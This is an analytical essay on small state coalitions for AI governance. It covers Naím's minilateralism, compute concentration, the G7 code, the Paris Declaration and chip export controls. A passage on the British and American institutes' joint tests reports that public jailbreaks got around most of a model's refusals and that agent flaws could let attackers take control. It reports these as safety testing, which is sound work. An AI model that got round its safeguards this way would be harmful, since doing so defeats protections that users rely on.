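# Minilateralism: small coalitions of states as a model for AI governance

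## What minilateralism means and the argument for it

Minilateralism is cooperation among the smallest group of states that its backers think can make a large difference to a particular problem. Under multilateralism, by contrast, governments seek agreement through forums open to all or nearly all states, such as the United Nations. The idea of minilateralism developed in debates over trade, finance, climate and nuclear weapons. Since 2023 governments have also tried small coalitions for artificial intelligence. The G7 countries wrote a voluntary code for AI developers in their Hiroshima process, the United States and Britain agreed to test models together, and the United States formed a group called Pax Silica with partners in the chip supply chain.

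Stewart Patrick, in *The New "New Multilateralism"* (2015), credits the political scientist Miles Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism" in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím with popularizing it. Most later writers start from Naím's version, published in *Foreign Policy* in 2009.

### Naím's magic number

Naím complained that countries had stopped reaching large accords. The last global trade agreement Naím could cite was from 1994, when 123 countries negotiated the creation of the World Trade Organization, and the last big nonproliferation agreement was from 1995. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had 184 ratifications, but the United States had not joined and many members had missed their targets. Naím's *Minilateralism* proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a given problem. Naím called this the magic number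 and expected it to vary with the problem.

| Problem | Countries at the table | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 20 (the G-20) | 85 percent of the world economy |
| Climate change | 20 | 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Nuclear proliferation | 21 | Recognized and de facto nuclear states, plus several other concerned powers |
| HIV/AIDS | 19 | Nearly two thirds of AIDS deaths |
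| African poverty | About 12 | The major donors and the sub-Saharan countries most in need |

Taken literally, the definition's two aims conflict, since the largest possible impact would require every country. In practice, Naím ranks states by their share of something, adds the shares from the top, and stops at a cut-off, which is 75 percent for emissions and 85 percent for the economy. Naím defends neither figure. The reason for including a country also varies. A share of emissions measures how much a country causes the problem, while a share of AIDS deaths measures how much it suffers from it. *Debating "Minilateralism"*, an early reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, raised a version of this concern, asking how anyone knows what the number is or which states make it up.

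Naím required that any country willing to accept the founders' rules be able to join later. He conceded that countries left off the list would call the approach "undemocratic and exclusionary". He didn't dispute the charge, and replied only that such defects are small next to permanent stalemate.

### Neighbouring terms

To form a minilateral group, at least in Naím's sense, states start with a problem and choose the members to suit it. A bilateral deal has two parties. A plurilateral agreement covers some members of a larger body and need not be as small as possible. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, for example, covers only the members that chose to sign it. An alliance is a standing commitment, usually to mutual defence, whose members choose one another before the next problem arises.

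Minilateralism is harder to distinguish from multilateralism. John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism, which Natorski (2025) adopts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is coordination among three or more states on general principles of conduct. A seven-country treaty could meet that definition. Vincent Pouliot, whom Natorski also cites, adds that multilateral dialogue is inclusive and non-discriminatory, which does separate the two. The lawyer Chris Brummer considers the form of an agreement as well as the number of countries involved, and associates minilateralism with informal, non-binding accords that replace treaties, according to *Confounding Ockham's Razor*, Chaffee's (2016) review of Brummer's 2014 book on the subject. Chaffee doubts that the practice is new and suspects that people now document it better.

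Popular usage is looser still. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?*, from January 2026, calls minilateralism "akin to" plurilateralism and gives as an example a green purchasing coalition with more than 100 members, which is hardly small.

### Choosing members by impact or by like-mindedness

A small coalition can bring together the states that matter most to a problem or the states that already trust each other. Naím chose the first approach, and his lists include many rivals. His essay names China as the world's largest air polluter, so the climate group would start with China and the United States. The G-20 includes both China and Russia. The nuclear group would include India and Pakistan, as well as North Korea. Among the first responses that Opinio Juris collected, Ian Bremmer argued that no institution without China, India, Russia and Brazil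 could fully address the biggest problems, and David Rothkopf called Naím's proposal a "coalition of the influential" to distinguish it from the coalition of the willing that invaded Iraq.

Like-minded states regard one another as sharing values or security interests, whether or not they are the states that matter most to the problem. The G7 is the standard example. According to Patrick, the United States grew tired of the G-20, whose diversity produced weak agreements, and returned to the G7 because its members wanted broadly similar things. Most AI coalitions are also groups of like-minded states. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes a partnership of democracies to build up compute, the processing power (mostly specialized chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. The partnership deliberately excludes China because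 its aim is for democracies to "pull ahead".

Rivals struggle to reach agreement, while friendly states may agree quickly but leave out the state whose conduct is the problem, or include several whose conduct hardly affects it. In a May 2025 snapshot by the research group Epoch AI, G7 members Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI computing clusters. Naím's argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to a like-minded group. The argument has four premises: universal talks are too slow or too weak, fewer parties agree more easily, a few states hold most of the power to act, and a small deal can grow.

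### Universal talks are too slow or too weak

The United Nations now has a record on AI to check this against. Member states agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2024 and settled its terms in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The terms allow up to two days of meetings a year. The first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, 22 months after the decision to create the Dialogue.

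More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended. But three international lawyers found no shared principles in the national statements, as they reported in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while Japan's statement and that of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The lawyers also found very little about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. They thought one recurring theme, universal access to the technology, could produce commitments. The next session is in May 2027.

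Nobody was negotiating at the Dialogue, so it would be unfair to call it a failed negotiation. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening, the Estonian co-chair says the objective is "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". The Dialogue is better evidence of how little nearly 200 governments were willing to authorize than of what they could agree on if they tried.

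The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has moved faster. Its 40 experts finished their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities, Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). So a universal body can be quick when its task is to assess evidence. It helps that the experts serve in a personal capacity and don't need instructions from their governments.

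The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Companies made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul in May 2024. At Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. New Delhi hosted a fourth summit in February 2026. None of these meetings produced a binding rule, even though Bletchley's 28 countries were close to Naím's 20 or 21 and included the states that mattered most. This weakens the case of those defenders of small coalitions who cite the lack of binding rules as a failure of big diplomacy.

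The main objection is that the number of states taking part may not be what makes talks weak. If the United States and China don't want binding limits, a smaller group won't produce them. Universal talks have also done better since 2009 than Naím's essay would suggest. Nearly every state adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, and UN members adopted a treaty on the high seas in 2023. No universal forum has so far produced a rule that binds AI developers, but it is less clear that the number of states is the reason.

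### Fewer parties agree more easily

The theory goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explained why large groups often fail to provide things that all their members want. Each member waits for the others to act, and the wait is longer in larger groups. Suppose a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member will pay for the good alone only if F × V is greater than C. In a group of 20 equal members, F is 1/20, so the good must be worth more than 20 times its cost before anyone pays for it alone. In a group of 193, it must be worth more than 193 times its cost.

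Olson's group, however, is everyone who benefits, and inviting fewer states does not make that group smaller. If 20 countries cut their emissions, the other 170 or so still benefit from the milder climate even if they do not cut theirs. Olson's argument supports a small coalition only when a few members have such large stakes that they would act anyway, or when members can keep the benefits to themselves. Patrick worries about the second possibility, in which small coalitions replace public goods with "club goods" for fewer states.

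A simpler argument is that smaller groups have fewer pairs of negotiators who may have a difference to settle. A group of n states has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the G7 has 21, Naím's group of 20 has 190, and the UN, with 193 members, has 18,528. The UN has about 28 times as many members as the G7 but about 880 times as many pairs.

The formula overstates the difficulty, because states don't all negotiate separately. When the 27 members of the European Union negotiate as one bloc, 193 parties become 167 and the number of pairs falls to 13,861. If the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members, also negotiates as a bloc, fewer than a thousand pairs remain. A chair who circulates one draft for everybody to amend reduces the work further. Extra parties can even help by offering trades that two deadlocked states could not make between themselves.

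Kahler's 1992 article supplied the word "minilateralism", but it fits poorly with Naím's argument. Kahler thought theorists had exaggerated the difficulty of cooperating in large numbers, and he pointed to institutional devices that make it manageable. He also observed that much post-war multilateralism had depended on great powers striking deals among themselves inside the large institutions. On this account, small groups and universal bodies worked together.

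The count also treats every pair as equally difficult, which is probably its worst fault. The United States and China are only one pair, but their talks have got about as far as the 28 countries at Bletchley did. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but made no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announced topics were incidents, risks and benefits. By 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI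 Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### A few states hold the power to act

About a tenth of the world's countries produce three quarters of its emissions, by Naím's figure. AI compute is far more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, counts 32 countries with data centres fit for advanced AI development and more than 150 with none.

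The magic number for a single task can change with the cut-off and with what is counted. For limiting the training of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time), Naím's 75 percent cut-off gives a magic number of two, because the United States alone falls just short and China brings the total to 82 percent. At the 85 percent cut-off from the trade example, two states are not enough. If only recent purchases count, the United States clears the 75 percent cut-off alone. Its share of the AI computing power bought in the first half of 2026 was 78 percent, according to a Taiwanese report on Epoch's data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

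More fundamentally, shares are the wrong measure for this task. Emissions add up, so an agreement that covers 75 percent of them addresses most of the problem. But a single training run outside an AI agreement can produce the model that the agreement exists to prevent, even if it uses a tiny part of the world's chips. The agreement therefore needs to include every state where somebody could complete such a run without the members' consent.

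On present evidence, that still means two states, the United States and China. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts a database in which they account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. The American share alone would be a poor guide, because China has reached this position with roughly a tenth of the world's compute.

The figures for China are uncertain and mostly err on the low side. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, generally legally, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimates. Counts by location include those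 rented chips in the host country's total.

The 18 percent in the rest of the world is nearly twice China's share, which in principle is enough hardware for a third contender. But it is scattered over many countries, and American or Chinese companies run much of it. The ITU report finds that firms from the two countries operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organizations use for AI work. The American and Chinese governments could therefore reach a good deal of foreign compute through their own companies.

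Two is therefore a reasonable number of states for restraining today's frontier developers. It is less convincing as a lasting answer, because the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls as methods improve, and a third state could buy enough chips to join them. Preventing that would require help from the places that make the chips, above all Taiwan, where manufacturers package nearly all advanced chips. A deal between two states would also ordinarily be called bilateral. It would be minilateral in Naím's sense because of the reason for choosing those two, and by that test it is closer to his 2009 proposal than a coalition of democracies is.

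### A small deal can grow

Naím expected small agreements to become the foundation for wider ones. They grow through open accession, in which a few founders settle the rules and then admit anyone who accepts them. Patrick's example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 with a handful of like-minded countries to intercept trade in weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they endorsed the founders' norms. This method appeals to founders partly because their original purpose is more likely to survive gradual enlargement than a negotiation with everyone at the start. Rivals can also make the first small agreement, as when the United States and China announced joint climate targets in November 2014, a year before nearly every state adopted the Paris agreement.

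A small coalition may not grow into a larger one. Opinio Juris pointed out in 2009 that regional trade groups can become rival blocs that fight trade wars with one another, and so block the global agreement they were meant to prepare. Founders who enjoy a club good have a reason to limit membership, and states that join later face rules they didn't help write.

A limit on frontier training would have another difficulty. Most of the 150 countries without a suitable data centre could sign without giving anything up, but their signatures would change very little. The founders would most need the signature of the next state to acquire enough compute, which would also have the most to gain from staying out. They would need something to offer that state or withhold from it, and access to chips is the obvious candidate.

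## Coalitions for safety rules and model testing

Members of the coalitions on AI model safety write voluntary rules for developers, compare test methods and sometimes test models together. These coalitions have no chips to offer or withhold. The United States helped found the early ones in 2023 and 2024, but signed neither of the two declarations that other governments launched in autumn 2026.

### The G7 code of conduct

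The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process at their summit there in May 2023. By 30 October they had agreed on 11 guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organizations developing the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, for example through red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and, where feasible, label AI-generated content.

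The governments agreed on the code in five months, which is fast and fits the argument that a few like-minded governments agree easily. But the code covers what companies should do. It did not require any of the governments to pass a law, and each remained free to apply it in its own way.

Outsiders had no organized way to see whether developers followed the code until February 2025, when the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework. Developers fill in a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD posts the answers online. Twenty organizations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. When the OECD analysed the answers in September 2025, it found that the firms with tools for marking AI-generated content were mostly the larger ones. The framework has mainly helped by making such comparisons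 possible. The OECD doesn't audit the answers, and a developer with poor practices can choose not to report.

Japan launched a wider Friends Group in May 2024, with 49 countries and regions. Its members endorse the process without having helped to write the code. In form, this is the open accession that Naím wanted. The group grew easily because joining requires almost nothing of a government. The duties fall on developers, and few of the Friends outside the G7 have any frontier developers.

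### Joint tests by the British and American institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the Bletchley summit. On 1 April 2024 they signed a memorandum promising to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and exchange staff and information.

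The memorandum gave neither institute a right to see unreleased models, so access depended on the companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute examine major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British partner on its feedback to the companies.

The institutes then jointly tested two unreleased models. In November 2024 they reported on the first, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with earlier ones. The model succeeded on 36 percent of the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 29 percent for the best earlier model. The American institute also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around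 a model's refusals, and most of them worked. In December the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 percent of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model.

Neither test stopped a release, and the institutes had no power to stop one. They also cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Still, someone outside the company had examined the model, which the G7 code does not guarantee.

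Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Their governments wanted them to concentrate on security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they continued to work with companies on those threats. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the systems the agent had access to. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Meanwhile, British testers were looking for ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

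That month the two governments also wrote the partnership between the renamed institutes into a broader technology deal, but Washington suspended talks on the deal in December over trade disputes. The testing relationship had survived a change of American president largely because both administrations worried about hacking and bioweapons, and nothing in the memorandum would have kept it going without those worries.

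### The network of institutes

The two institutes also belong to a larger network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name also leaves out "safety" and describes work that governments can do together despite different views on regulation.

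One of the network's joint exercises, led by Singapore's institute, examined whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Nine of the ten members took part, all but the United States. They prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and used them to test two models that anyone could download. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model and human reviewers both graded the answers.

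The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The automatic grader's agreement with the human reviewers also varied. The second result is probably more useful to other testers, because an institute that relied on automatic grading alone could misjudge a model in some languages without noticing.

The exercise also shows that the states a coalition needs can differ even between two tasks within AI safety. Nobody would count Kenya among the countries needed to restrain frontier training, but a test in Kiswahili needs people who speak it.

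### Evian and the Call for Control

At their June 2026 summit in Evian, France, the G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The name suggests that they would choose partners by trust rather than impact. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that like-minded allies are best placed to cooperate deeply on AI.

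On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a different kind of coalition with their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Reports of its size differ. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatures, but two are Finnish and one is the European Commission president's, which leaves 20 countries. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or the higher figure may count Finland twice.

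The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

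Only the second request calls for action mainly from governments like the signatories, and it has no deadline and nobody to check progress. The third is in effect a small coalition's request for a universal institution.

The Call has about as many countries as Naím's groups, but its founders didn't select them by impact. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that didn't sign. The signatories aren't obvious allies. They include Germany and Canada but also Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Many are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real diplomatic or technical weight.

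### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, some of the same governments went further and got companies to sign as well. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026, and around 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The declaration cites the Hiroshima process and the Call for Control as groundwork.

The list of signatories was still changing as governments published it. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The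 companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian version lists the same nine companies plus Sakana AI.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the states and bodies below, only Canada has joined all four initiatives.

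| | Hiroshima process (2023) | Institute network (2024) | Call for Control (launch list, 2026) | Paris Declaration (10 November 2026 list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | No | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Through the EU | Yes | No |
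| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and creating a public repository for them. They accepted responsibility according to their role, which for developers includes following safety standards. They also committed to sharing information about serious incidents and precursors to serious harm.

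Developers make the most concrete promise, which is to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise covers training and internal use as well as public release. They also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Other parts are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

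Even the commitment to verification is uncertain. The Dutch text and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits the word from the same list. No signatory is responsible for verifying what the others do. It is too early to credit the declaration with changing how companies behave.

### Company signatures without the American government

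OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration that the US government did not. The government's absence hardly matters for some of the promises, because companies can keep them without its permission. OpenAI, for example, can publish the known risks of its models and build a way to shut down its own training runs. For these promises, a company's signature may even matter more than a government's, since the company operates the systems.

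In the commitment on safety standards, by contrast, signatories promise to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. For the three American companies, the main authority is the American government. The American standards are missing, and the French and Norwegian governments can't supply them by signing a declaration in Paris.

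So far Washington seems to prefer that companies supervise themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" in late September 2026, after a meeting at the White House. If the competent authority asks for no more than self-policing, the Paris promise of "strict compliance" adds little.

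A company also can't make commitments for its competitors. If OpenAI shuts down a training run because the model shows dangerous behaviour, it bears the whole loss, while Google, which signed nothing in Paris, can carry on with a similar model. The American government could impose the same rule on both. Company signatures could achieve this only if every developer capable of such a run signed and complied, and no Chinese developer has signed.

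The signatory governments have some power over American companies because they control access to their own markets. France, Finland and the Netherlands belong to the European Union, whose AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they train them. Developers that want European customers therefore have a reason to cooperate. This power is much weaker when a company trains and uses a model only inside its own American data centres, the case in which the shutdown promise would matter most.

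Company signatures can therefore substitute for the American government's on disclosure and on safety measures that a developer can take alone, but not on promises that are costly to keep and that competitors haven't made.

This also weakens one of the better arguments for many overlapping coalitions. Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another path when one fails. But nearly all the coalitions described here depend on the same few American companies, and hence on what the US government requires or allows, so they aren't independent paths. Kerry and colleagues accept a similar limit for military AI, where they think no broad consensus is possible until the United States and China agree.

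### What voluntary testing can achieve

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. The missing limits may be the bigger problem, because without them even a government with full enforcement powers would not know which test results should make a developer stop.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that shared test methods are useful without enforcement. The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, supports this. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that minor differences in method could affect the results. Two competent institutes could therefore report different scores for the same model, and a developer could quote the more flattering one. Agreeing on a method makes that harder. It also requires little of governments,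 and any country that later decides to regulate can use the method in its own law. The standard format and shared repository promised in Paris would help for the same reasons.

Voluntary tests can also lead companies to fix flaws, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them, since customers don't want a product that strangers can hijack. Delaying a profitable model because of a test result is harder, and the joint American and British tests have produced no public example of a company doing so. Shared testing is good evidence that small coalitions can find problems and help companies fix them, but weak evidence that they can make a company delay a release.

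Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, Stanciuc reported. The G20 includes the two governments with direct power over most frontier developers, but its diversity has produced weak agreements before. On 12 November 2026, Britain also agreed with Norway to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

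## Coalitions over AI chips and their supply chain

Some coalitions can offer or withhold AI chips, or the machines and minerals needed to make them. A denial coalition tries to keep a technology from outsiders, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did when they restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023. A supply coalition tries to secure a technology and its inputs for its own members, which is the main purpose of Pax Silica, launched by the United States in December 2025. Many governments take part in both kinds. A supply coalition can usually still work if one government stays out, but a single absence can be enough to make a denial coalition fail.

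### How a choke point works

Denial depends on a choke point, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can withhold the product from others. Chip production has several, including lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The previous generation, immersion lithography, prints with longer-wavelength light through a film of water.

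| Stage | Supplier countries | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1 | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Immersion lithography | 2 | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) |
| Making the most advanced processors | 3 | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) |
| Etching circuits into the wafer | At least 3, including China | Lam Research and Applied Materials (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan), AMEC and Naura (China) |

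Every advanced chip has to pass through every stage of production, so a coalition that controls one stage can stop production. To control a stage, the coalition needs every supplier whose product is good enough. If three countries sell China 50, 30 and 20 machines of some type a year, and the first two agree to stop, China can still buy from the third.

1. Chinese factories lose 80 machines a year and offer the remaining supplier more money.
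2. The remaining supplier expands production to take the orders.
3. If it can make 80 more machines, China is back at 100 after a delay.
4. The manufacturers that stopped selling now have less money for research and a stronger competitor, so they press their governments to lift the controls.

A coalition denies China the sales its members give up, minus whatever outsiders can add. The coalition in the example held 80 percent of the market, which would satisfy Naím's cut-off for emissions, yet it denied China nothing. If the third country could add only ten machines, the same coalition would deny China 70. The outsider's capacity to expand therefore matters more than its present share. In etching, some of the outsiders are Chinese companies, which no coalition against China could recruit.

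### The American, Dutch and Japanese controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. American toolmakers had to stop serving China's most advanced chip factories, but Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands could in principle take over some of that business. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on the more advanced immersion lithography machines followed in September. The Dutch government had kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019 by withholding an export licence.

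Chinese factories stocked up on machines in the eleven months between the American rules and the Dutch ones. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to about 36 percent in 2024. Many of the machines were older models that the rules did not cover.

The partners aligned their controls partly because they agreed with Washington and partly because American law can reach their companies' exports. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American content, and in October 2023 the United States cut that share to zero for some lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. ASML has good reason to comply, since the light source in its EUV machines comes from its subsidiary in San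 Diego. The Dutch government can either write its own controls and decide on licences itself, or leave those decisions to Washington.

The United States rewarded governments that adopted their own export controls. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel or Singapore.

Of all the AI coalitions, this one comes closest to Naím's idea of choosing members by impact, because the three countries were included for making the machines. But Naím imagined countries working together to solve a shared problem, and the Dutch and Japanese governments were partly protecting their companies from American law. The disagreement has continued. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Dutch government was lobbying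 against a bill in Washington that would let the United States block ASML from selling some machines to China.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Finished chips are harder to control than the machines that make them. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs regular service from its manufacturer. A buyer in a third country can resell a chip, or rent out its computing power without moving it at all. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to close these routes with a rule on the worldwide spread, or "diffusion", of AI chips. It sorted countries into three tiers:

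- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.
- China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy the chips.

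The United States wrote the rule alone and ranked countries largely by how far it trusted them. Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The European Commission protested this split because goods move freely between member states.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It preferred to deal with governments one at a time, and in November 2025 it approved companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

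The ban on sales to China also loosened. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the previous generation, but kept the newer Blackwell chips off limits. The matter was still unsettled in November. According to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, Washington was increasingly worried about China's efforts to get Nvidia's best chips, and AI and technology trade were among the issues for a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen.

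### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Export controls on chips have probably reduced how much computing power Chinese developers own. Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted markets brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data centre revenue before the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a tenth of the computing power acquired since 2022. The comparison is rough, because revenue isn't computing power and American companies would have spent heavily anyway. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

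Smuggling has made up part of the loss. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips account for a third of China's compute, which would mean smuggling has increased the total by half. Even so, China remains far behind the United States in hardware.

Domestic substitution is harder to measure. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV, by exposing each layer several times on immersion machines. This method is slower than EUV and spoils more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts thought the number would be several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of components that TSMC made for an intermediary.

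Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the best test of a complete choke point because the machines have only one supplier, which has never delivered one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Six years of being denied the machines had not stopped China from trying to build its own, but it still had no EUV production.

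The controls have affected AI models less than hardware. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier. DeepSeek, one of the best known, trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 rules. Because the H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, this case reflects where the United States first set the limits more than it proves that the controls failed, as their opponents claim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. A chip shortage may also hurt developers more when they run experiments and serve customers than in a single training run.

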